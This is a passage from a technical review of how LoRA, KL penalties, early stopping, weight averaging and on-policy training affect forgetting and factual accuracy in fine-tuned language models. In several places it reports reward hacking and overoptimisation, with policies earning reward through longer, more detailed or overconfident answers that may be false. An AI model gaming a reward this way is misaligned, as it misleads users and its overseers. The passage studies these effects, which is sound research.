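The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to this overlap. One such increase rarely matters, but many add up, and their typical total grows with √(Mρ²), where M is the number of new facts and ρ² is their average squared overlap with the old one. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy". It will first forget facts where the right answer had only a narrow lead, which matches the larger losses on facts the models only partly knew.

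The equations also suggest why LoRA helps so little. ΔW is a single column times a single row, so it has rank one, and in this simplified picture even the smallest adapter can make exactly the change that does the damage. A low rank limits how many independent changes the adapter can make, but not how much they overlap with stored facts. Penalties on the size of weight changes have a similar weakness because they apply to harmful and harmless changes alike, whereas self-distillation acts directly on the answer scores. The picture is rough because W stands for the behaviour of the whole network. Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much.

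### Ordinary instruction data

Because lists of isolated facts are an unusual training set, Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the same family of instruction data used to train AlpacaFarm's SFT model. They tested it on 229 questions about facts they had classed as well known to the original model, and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to the reference answers on 200 AlpacaEval instructions.

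| Training | Preferred on AlpacaEval | Known facts before training | Known facts after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Attention matrices only | 47.2% | 81.7% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that standard SFT lost 7.4 points, or 17 questions, from the peak of 86.9% it reached after the third pass. Measured from the start of training, the loss is six questions, which could easily be chance. The gap of about six points between standard SFT and the two alternatives is more persuasive, but it comes from one run of each method on a small model. Kaplan and colleagues didn't run LoRA on this data.

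If the result holds for larger models, it suggests protecting facts during SFT, before PPO begins. Pythia and the Llama-2 biographies also lost most of their accuracy during SFT.

### What LoRA still loses

LoRA can still cause a large loss of general skills. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics with rank-16 adapters and measured general skills with the same three tests as Biderman and colleagues. Plain LoRA scored 60.9% on those tests and 24.8% in mathematics. Their method, LaLoRA, estimates how sensitive the model's existing skills are to each adapter weight, then penalises changes to the sensitive ones. It scored 64.9% on the general tests and 24.0% in mathematics. Plain LoRA therefore ended four points lower than LaLoRA in general skills and only 0.8 points higher in mathematics.

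LaLoRA had an advantage because Sliwa and colleagues estimated the sensitivities from small batches of the same three datasets. But even a plain penalty on all changes to the adapter recovered 2.4 points without reducing performance in mathematics. A low rank evidently still allows harmful changes that the new task doesn't require.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) report the most striking losses of factual knowledge in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between one and 3,000 new facts with rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, then tested it on 21,036 facts. Even at rank 1, the adapter learned 98% of 3,000 new facts.

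Before training, the model always answered 2,732 of the test questions correctly. After learning one new fact, it failed five of them every time, and after learning ten, it failed 409 (15%) every time. Ten facts fit into one training batch, so ten passes over them update the rank-1 adapter about ten times. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also tended to fall as the number of new facts grew.

Much of this was a change in behaviour. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, for example by replying that it couldn't find any information. After training on ten facts, it never declined. It also began to repeat the same answers, giving the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. Such overused answers accounted for 29% of the 409 lost facts. A model that overuses "Alençon" may still store the right answer, so these losses don't necessarily mean that training erased the facts.

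Pletenev and colleagues didn't run full fine-tuning, so their results can't show which method is worse. They also used a learning rate of 0.001, twice the highest value that Biderman and colleagues recommend trying, and Shuttleworth and colleagues saw LoRA do the most damage at high learning rates. But the experiment does show that a rank-1 adapter, about as small as LoRA gets, can stop a model from saying it doesn't know an answer.

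### What carries over to PPO

PPO supplies no target text, so it gives the model far fewer chances to memorise new facts. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained the same adapter with SFT and with GRPO on tasks in which some answers contained a secret number. SFT stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. Like PPO, GRPO learns only from answers the model itself produces, and the model rarely or never produced the secret.

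In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, models forgot mainly because they were trained on thousands of new facts that resembled old ones. PPO therefore mostly lacks this cause of forgetting. The exception is that when a policy invents a date and the whole answer scores well, the update makes that date more likely, much as if it had appeared in a training text. But the policy would learn the date only if it kept producing it and kept being rewarded. Across 20,000 varied prompts, the policy repeats habits such as adding another detail or sounding certain, so PPO is more likely to teach those than particular falsehoods.

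Fine-tuning can still make facts harder to recall when the training data contains no new facts. Kaplan and colleagues looked separately at facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled only weakly. In their initial sorting, the right answers to these sometimes appeared in random samples but were never the model's first choice. Training only on facts the model recalled reliably cut accuracy on the weakly recalled ones from about 16% to 4% or 5%. They suggest that the training reinforced a way of answering that works for reliably recalled facts and made the weakly recalled ones less accessible. PPO could have a similar effect on biographies of obscure people. Nobody knows whether LoRA would prevent it, since this test used full fine-tuning.

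Placing adapters on attention alone probably also reduces how much they can memorise. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues found that attention adapters stored 0.53 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.27 for feed-forward adapters of about the same size. The lower capacity would protect facts during SFT on unfamiliar material, but it should matter less in PPO, where there is less to memorise.

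The supervised results therefore make it plausible that LoRA would preserve some factual accuracy under PPO, but they don't predict an effect as large as Sun and colleagues measured. LoRA prevented about a third of the forgetting in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, where new facts were plentiful. In the PPO runs, it avoided 71% to 94% of the loss in factual precision, although there were few new facts to cause interference. Better-preserved facts are unlikely to explain all of that benefit. The LoRA policies may also have learned to add fewer doubtful details, or the fully tuned model that Sun and colleagues borrowed may have been unusually poor.

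## Does low rank limit what reinforcement learning can change?

At commonly used ranks, LoRA does little to limit how well a model learns to earn reward. It may keep the model's outputs closer to the starting model's, but the main experiment that reports this has a serious confound. These findings bear on the PPO runs by Sun and colleagues because, if LoRA protected factuality by restraining the policy, it should restrain the policy in other reinforcement learning too. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program rewards correct answers. None of the experiments measured the factuality of free text, so they can test whether LoRA restrains the policy, but not whether it protects factuality.

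### Rank 1 can be enough

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). It tested each method at a range of learning rates. At its best learning rate, LoRA reached about the same reward as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1.

A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B gave nearly identical learning curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning. With both methods, the model's reasoning also grew longer as it began to check its work and backtrack. Training rewarded only correct answers, so this change was a side effect, and it appeared as readily with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

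Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result because a reward contains so little information. In SFT, every token of an example answer is something to learn. In reinforcement learning, an answer of thousands of tokens earns a single verdict, right or wrong, which is worth at most one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the total was at most

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits.

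A rank-1 adapter on all the large matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At 0.53 bits per parameter, the lower of the two rates Tan and colleagues measured for adapters, it can store 1.6 million bits, five times as many as required. The true requirement is probably smaller, because a verdict provides a full bit only when the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the model already solves a problem 90% of the time, each verdict on it provides about 0.47 bits.

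A learned reward model gives graded scores, which can contain more than one bit each. But even if the policy wrote ten answers to each of AlpacaFarm's 20,000 PPO instructions and every score supplied ten bits, the total would be 2 million bits, compared with the 16.7 million parameters that Sun and colleagues trained.

This calculation concerns how much a model can learn from the reward. An adapter with enough capacity to learn everything the reward encourages can also learn the harmful behavior it encourages by mistake. Some of that behavior, such as adding more detail and sounding certain, takes little capacity to learn.

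In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA does. Their method, TinyLoRA, combines each weight matrix's main directions in fixed random ways and trains only how much of each combination to add. Many matrices can share these trained parameters. Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. SFT with 13 parameters reached only 83%.

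The paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model from a different evaluation, so part of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, training 196 parameters produced 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

Morris and colleagues also found that training more parameters tended to lead to higher rewards and longer answers. Extremely small adapters might therefore limit how much a model adds to its answers. But the smallest adapter Morris and colleagues tested had about a millionth as many parameters as Sun and colleagues trained.

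### LoRA with human preferences

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from Google, is the closest of these comparisons to ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained PaLM 2 S with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using the same reward model for both. Like Sun and colleagues, they put adapters only on the attention matrices. They used a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to PPO, with a KL penalty. A larger model then judged the answers.

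| Training of PaLM 2 S | Answers judged harmless | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 75.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 98.2% | 57.9% | 85.0% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 96.7% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 97.7% | 58.3% | 85.7% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 96.4% | 61.3% | 86.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.6% | 63.0% | 87.0% |

With rank 1, LoRA achieved the whole gain in harmlessness and 95% of the gain on summaries, but only 61% of the gain in helpfulness. The differences between ranks are irregular, so some are probably noise. Still, answers to open-ended questions leave more room for doubtful details than summaries do, and a model that learns less from the helpfulness reward might add fewer such details. That explanation doesn't fit the AlpacaFarm experiment well, because LoRA matched the win rate of full fine-tuning there.

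LoRA also doesn't prevent reward hacking. In the WebGPT runs by Singhal and colleagues, PPO with LoRA still raised the reward through longer answers. In the runs by Sun and colleagues, win rates still fell once the policy had moved too far from the reference. Neither study ran full fine-tuning under matched conditions, so LoRA could still make reward hacking slower or milder.

### Does drift grow with rank?

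Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* that low rank lets a policy earn the same reward while changing its outputs less. They derived an upper limit on the KL divergence between the trained and original policies in a simplified model, then measured the divergence in real models.

The simplified model has one layer and makes yes-or-no predictions. Its adapter starts with matrices A₀ and B₀, which training changes by ΔA and ΔB. If both changes are small, the layer's output for an input x changes by about

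B₀ΔA x + ΔB A₀x.

Rottman and colleagues limit the size of this change using the sizes of the matrices and the input, and then convert it into a limit on the divergence:

KL ≤ μe^μ, where μ = √(kd) ( ‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖ ).

Here k is the rank, d is the length of the input vector, and ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of M, which is the most that M can stretch a vector. If ΔA and ΔB stay the same size, μ grows with the square root of the rank. Longer training and higher learning rates also raise the limit by allowing larger changes.

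The derivation assumes plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and random starting values for both matrices, although B normally starts at zero. It also leaves out how later layers of a real network can amplify early changes. Rottman and colleagues therefore present the formula as intuition rather than a numerical prediction.

Even the intuition is doubtful, because the proof doesn't need the factor √k. A matrix can't stretch a vector by more than its largest singular value, whatever its rank. Rank would still have some effect on the limit, because the largest singular value of a random A₀ tends to grow with the number of rows. But if d is 2,048, going from rank 4 to rank 128 raises the estimate of that value by only about 20%. A higher upper limit also doesn't show that the divergence itself rises with rank.

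Rottman and colleagues provide better evidence by measuring the effect of rank. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters for 300 GRPO steps on GSM8K, at ranks from 4 to 128. In all three families, divergence grew with rank and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 or more than at ranks of 16 or less. Removing the KL penalty had little effect on accuracy, changing scores on three tests by −0.7 to +2.2 points when averaged over the ranks.

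For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, they also compared LoRA and full fine-tuning, each with and without the KL penalty, a comparison Sun and colleagues couldn't make. Rank-16 LoRA ended with a reward just below 4.0 either way. Full fine-tuning ended at 3.0 with the penalty and at zero without it. The LoRA policies also stayed about ten times closer to the reference than the fully tuned ones, whereas the penalty reduced divergence only modestly. At face value, these results strongly support the idea that LoRA acts as a regulariser.

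The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Rottman and colleagues appear to have used the same rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for every run. But LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines Lab confirmed for reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that GRPO with full fine-tuning became unstable above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁶. The fully tuned Gemma model may therefore have collapsed because the rate was too high for full fine-tuning, and LoRA may have drifted less because the same rate was low for LoRA.

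The LoRA runs may also have learned little. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored between 75.6% and 77.6% on GSM8K after training at the various ranks. Morris and colleagues report 76.0% for the same model before training, and more than 85% after GRPO with as few as 63 trained parameters. The two evaluations may differ, so this isn't conclusive, but a policy that has learned almost nothing will stay close to its reference.

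Rank alone also doesn't determine drift. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared standard LoRA with two variants that have the same low-rank form but different starting values. PiSSA starts its adapter from the largest singular directions of the original matrix, and MiLoRA from the smallest. Both drifted further from the original policy than standard LoRA did, and their rewards collapsed.

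### Why studies disagree about rank

Two other studies varied the rank and reached opposite conclusions about which ranks are risky. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, mainly with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on very hard mathematics problems. Neither study used a KL penalty in these runs.

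| Trained weights | Yin and colleagues: average of six mathematics tests | Kazakov and Javat: hard mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | not tested | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% | 76.2% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% | 77.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | not tested | 73.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | not tested | 4.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | not tested | 2.3% |
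| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% | 77.3% |

The untrained model in the first study also scored 40.5%, so rank-1 training produced no average gain. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum adapter size. However, they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and tried only lower alternatives. Rank 1 might have done better at a higher rate, as it did for Thinking Machines Lab. Switching rank-32 LoRA from DAPO to plain GRPO also lowered the score to 40.5%, so the choice of algorithm mattered as much as the difference between rank 32 and rank 1.

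DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the length of each matrix column separately from its direction, scored 46.6% at rank 32. Full fine-tuning scored lower, so the number of trained weights can't be the only limit on learning. At 7 billion parameters, DoRA and LoRA scored almost the same, at 55.0% and 54.8%.

Kazakov and Javat found that low-rank adaptation failed suddenly at high rank. Full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, did not collapse, so the lack of a tight rank limit does not by itself explain the failure. The rank at which training collapsed also depended on batch size. When they doubled the batch size, the score at rank 64 fell from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a second random seed gave nearly the same result. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate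 schedule.

They also measured how many directions each adapter used, giving more weight to directions with larger singular values. An adapter of rank 8 used about 4.7 directions and one of rank 256 used about 18. The rank was 32 times higher, but the number of directions was less than four times higher, so a high-rank adapter can make a much simpler change than its rank allows.

At rank 8, which Sun and colleagues used, LoRA scored within three points of full fine-tuning in both studies. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) found that average reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 as rank rose from 8 to 128. These results give little reason to expect rank 8 to weaken the effect of a reward.

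Adapter placement may matter more than rank. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on attention alone learned less than adapters on the feed-forward layers, in both reinforcement learning and SFT. In SFT, this held even when both had about the same number of parameters. So if LoRA did restrain the AlpacaFarm policies, the frozen feed-forward layers could be the reason.

### Full fine-tuning leaves many weights unchanged

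LoRA has less damage to prevent if reinforcement learning on all of a model's weights also leaves most of them unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of released models before and after fine-tuning, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged, including 80.8% in a model trained with PPO. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

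Two further experiments, one with DPO and one with reinforcement learning, trained only the weights that had changed in an earlier run. The resulting models were nearly identical to the fully tuned ones. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run lowered the share of unchanged weights only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that these sparse changes had more than 99% of the highest possible rank. A sparse change can have full rank. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix with non-zero entries all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere changes only 0.02% of the weights, but it has full rank. LoRA instead restricts the rank of the change, and even a rank-1 change can alter every weight. Merging an adapter will therefore usually alter more weights than full reinforcement learning does.

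Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most models run in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky explain that rounding to this format erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step is about 0.000003, so the weight would need around 26 steps in the same direction before the model's calculations changed. In their experiments, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. They also cite evidence that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

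Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than SFT even after accounting for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure designed for bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that PPO changed more weights as training went on.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training text. Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model already finds fairly likely, so it needs only small adjustments. About 91% of weights stayed the same when they used SFT to train a model on its own correct answers, but only about 7% did when they used DPO with text unlike the model's own. PPO trains on the policy's own answers with or without LoRA, so it should need only small adjustments either way. LoRA's benefit in the AlpacaFarm test is therefore less likely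 to have come from preventing large-scale damage to the weights.

### Does a lower-rank change protect knowledge?

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the rank of the change after full reinforcement learning. It splits the change in each weight matrix into rank-1 terms, keeps only the largest term and scales it up to the size of the whole change. The resulting model keeps nearly all of the gain in reasoning.

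General knowledge held up less well. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five models and tested them on MMLU. In four of the five, the rank-1 version scored 2.6 to 3.1 points lower than the fully trained model. Full training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 74.6% to 74.3%, but the rank-1 version scored 71.2%. Scores on a safety test also fell by about four points in the same four models. The fifth model improved on both tests, but its training had included SFT as well as reinforcement learning.

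This is a counterexample to the idea that a lower-rank change must do less damage to a model's knowledge. It doesn't show that LoRA would cause the same loss, because scaling up one term changes the model much more in a single direction than the original training did. When Ye and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter from the start, the change it learned had almost no overall similarity to the extracted one, so its effect on knowledge could be different.

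## Do KL penalties, early stopping and weight averaging protect factuality?

KL penalties, early stopping and weight averaging can all reduce the side effects of fine-tuning, but there is little evidence that they protect factuality, which most of the relevant studies didn't measure. Like LoRA, these methods can keep the policy close to its starting point. That helps if the reward favours false claims but hurts if the reward would have corrected them. Staying close to the starting point also can't recover accuracy that the model lost during SFT, because RLHF starts from the SFT model.

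### What a KL penalty does to a false answer

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective shows what the penalty would do if training worked perfectly. For a single prompt, training maximises

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

where E is the average over answers y sampled from the policy π. The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

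J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference as a prior belief about which answers are good and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, a reward that favours falsehoods is misleading evidence.

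Suppose the reference model gives a cautious true answer 70% of the time and a detailed false one 30% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^(1/β), where β is the KL penalty coefficient, if that answer scores one point higher than the true one, and divides them by the same factor if it scores one point lower.

| β | Factor | False answer, if the reward favours it | False answer, if the reward favours the true one |
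|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | e⁵⁰ | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 76% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 32% | 28% |

A stronger penalty slows the shift but doesn't change its direction. If the reward favours the false answer, no value of β brings that answer's share below the original 30%. A strong penalty also preserves most of the errors that training would otherwise have removed when the reward favours the true answer.

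The size of the divergence is also a poor guide to harm. Raising the probability of the false answer from 30% to 41% produces a divergence of only 0.03. If a policy learned to begin every answer with a greeting that the reference model used one time in ten, the divergence would be log 10, or 2.3. The penalty for this harmless change would be about 80 times as large.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning works without one.

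Two experiments varied the KL penalty and measured false claims. In the LoRA runs by Sun and colleagues, removing the penalty lowered FActScore by one point, which is within the margin of error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward for factual accuracy instead of human approval. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.001, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, which contained few hallucinations but did worse on AlpacaEval. With β at 0.003, the answers stayed informative and the model still hallucinated less than before training. In that experiment, the penalty protected helpfulness while the reward improved factuality.

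### Early stopping and reward overoptimisation

Early stopping means ending training, or choosing an earlier checkpoint, before the policy has moved too far. Its purpose is to limit reward overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to predict falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a reward model affects answer quality, without paying people to judge every checkpoint. They replaced human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and called its score the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then used PPO to train a policy to maximise a proxy's score, and used the gold reward to check whether the answers were really improving.

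The gold reward rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If the formula holds that far, the reward falls back to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

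In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. The penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance, but no measurable gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

Later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit on drift could therefore do little to prevent longer answers, which are likely to contain more errors. *Revisiting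 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses the 2022 results as its closest empirical precedent.

None of this work measured factuality. The gold reward imitates human raters, so it peaks when the answers please them most. If raters prefer detailed false answers, factuality could keep falling until the reward peaks. Choosing a checkpoint by win rate, as Dubois and colleagues did for AlpacaFarm, has the same weakness. To protect factuality, developers would have to measure it at each checkpoint and accept a lower reward if factuality peaked before the reward did.

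### Mixing in pretraining data

Another approach is to keep training the model on its old material, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. The scores they wanted to restore were for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) and translation from French. The term they added to the KL-penalised objective was

γ E[ log π(z) ],

where z is a piece of pretraining text. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as PPO answers. This version, called PPO-ptx, reduced the losses on every benchmark and even beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it remained behind GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Contractors liked its answers about as much as those from plain PPO, so the price in helpfulness was small.

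Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing pretraining text into PPO training. It greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores, and using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in PPO, whereas pretraining text covers many more subjects and tasks.

SQuAD and DROP provide a passage that contains the answer, so recovering those scores is weak evidence that a model recalls facts. The result on TruthfulQA is not encouraging either, because the only InstructGPT model that did worse than GPT-3 was the smallest PPO-ptx model. Pretraining text repeats many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, so rewarding a model for predicting that text could reinforce them.

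### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging takes place after training. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights afterwards, the averaged model has the weights

θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀),

where α is between 0 and 1. With LoRA, this simply means multiplying the adapter's correction by α.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared weight averaging with other ways of reducing the "alignment tax", the abilities a model loses during RLHF. The researchers trained OpenLLaMA-3B on the HH preference data, mainly with rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was then fine-tuned on the answers the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell.

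The alternatives to weight averaging included early stopping, penalties on the distance between old and new weights, a penalty on changes in the outputs, and LoRA. All of them reduced the loss of abilities but also lowered the reward. For a given reward, weight averaging preserved more of the model's abilities than nearly all the alternatives. In separate PPO runs, it was also much more effective than KL penalties with β between 0.05 and 0.2.

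Mixing in pretraining data did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that even a large sample covered too little of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text to preserve every ability. The same problem would affect facts about obscure people, who would rarely appear in a small sample.

The comparison with LoRA has limits. The LoRA models learned from the best answers of an earlier, unrestricted run, which is closer to SFT than to PPO, where a model learns from its own answers. The researchers also tried adapters on the feed-forward layers alone or on both the feed-forward and attention layers, whereas Sun and colleagues adapted only the attention layers.

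The same paper suggests that LoRA might also do well with PPO because full fine-tuning was unstable. When β was below 0.05, fully tuned models collapsed before reaching their best reward, with warning signs such as sudden refusals and incomplete sentences. Lin and colleagues note that LoRA may reach a higher reward because it avoids such collapses. The fully tuned AlpacaFarm model had not collapsed, since its win rate matched LoRA's, but a milder instability could have damaged its factuality. LoRA's advantage would then come from steadier training instead of better-preserved knowledge.

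Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without lowering the reward. By the formula above, that would keep only a fifth of the change made by RLHF, so it would be surprising if the reward did not fall. They may have used α there for the weight on the original model.

Another version of weight averaging uses different ratios for the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small, but they suggest that averaging need not make a model less helpful.

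The tests did not measure the factuality of free text. Weight averaging might restore some facts and make the model guess less, but halving the change in the weights doesn't necessarily halve the number of new errors, because a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning may limit forgetting even without a KL penalty, because it trains the model on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss on the benchmarks, whereas SFT reached similar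 performance only with substantial forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the original among those that are always right. For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and phrases the correct answer in three ways, with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%. Keeping only the correct answers doubles each probability, to 60%, 30% and 10%, and the new policy's KL divergence from the original is log 2, or 0.7. If SFT instead teaches the model always to use the third phrasing, the model is also always right, but the divergence is log 20, or 3.0.

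To test whether this distance determines forgetting, they ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whether they had used SFT or reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

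They also worked out which labels would teach the digit task with the least possible divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence, at least in the small network, that forgetting depends on how far the outputs end up from the original ones rather than on the training algorithm.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model with one old behaviour and one new one. SFT on new examples alone eventually eliminates the old behaviour, while mixing in 10% old examples keeps it at 10%. KL-penalised reinforcement learning also preserves the old behaviour, but the analysis assumes a training target that already includes it.

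These results are less reassuring for RLHF, which rewards approval. Among policies that please raters, the one closest to the original model may be one that gives plausible false answers more often, when the original gave them only some of the time. *RL's Razor* also reports no separate score for TruthfulQA, so the average could hide a loss of truthfulness. Staying close to the original model may also slow learning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than SFT but learned the new task more slowly.

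### Does divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

Later studies differ on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models trained to be safe and helpful lost more of both qualities the more they diverged during later training on mathematics, although larger models lost less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

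Other experiments found no relationship between divergence and forgetting, or found less forgetting with more divergence. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between divergence and accuracy on an earlier task under GRPO. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested models that were learning new information. On one dataset, more divergence came with more forgetting, but on a set of biomedical questions it often came with less. That study had only six runs for each combination of model and task, so its correlations are very uncertain.

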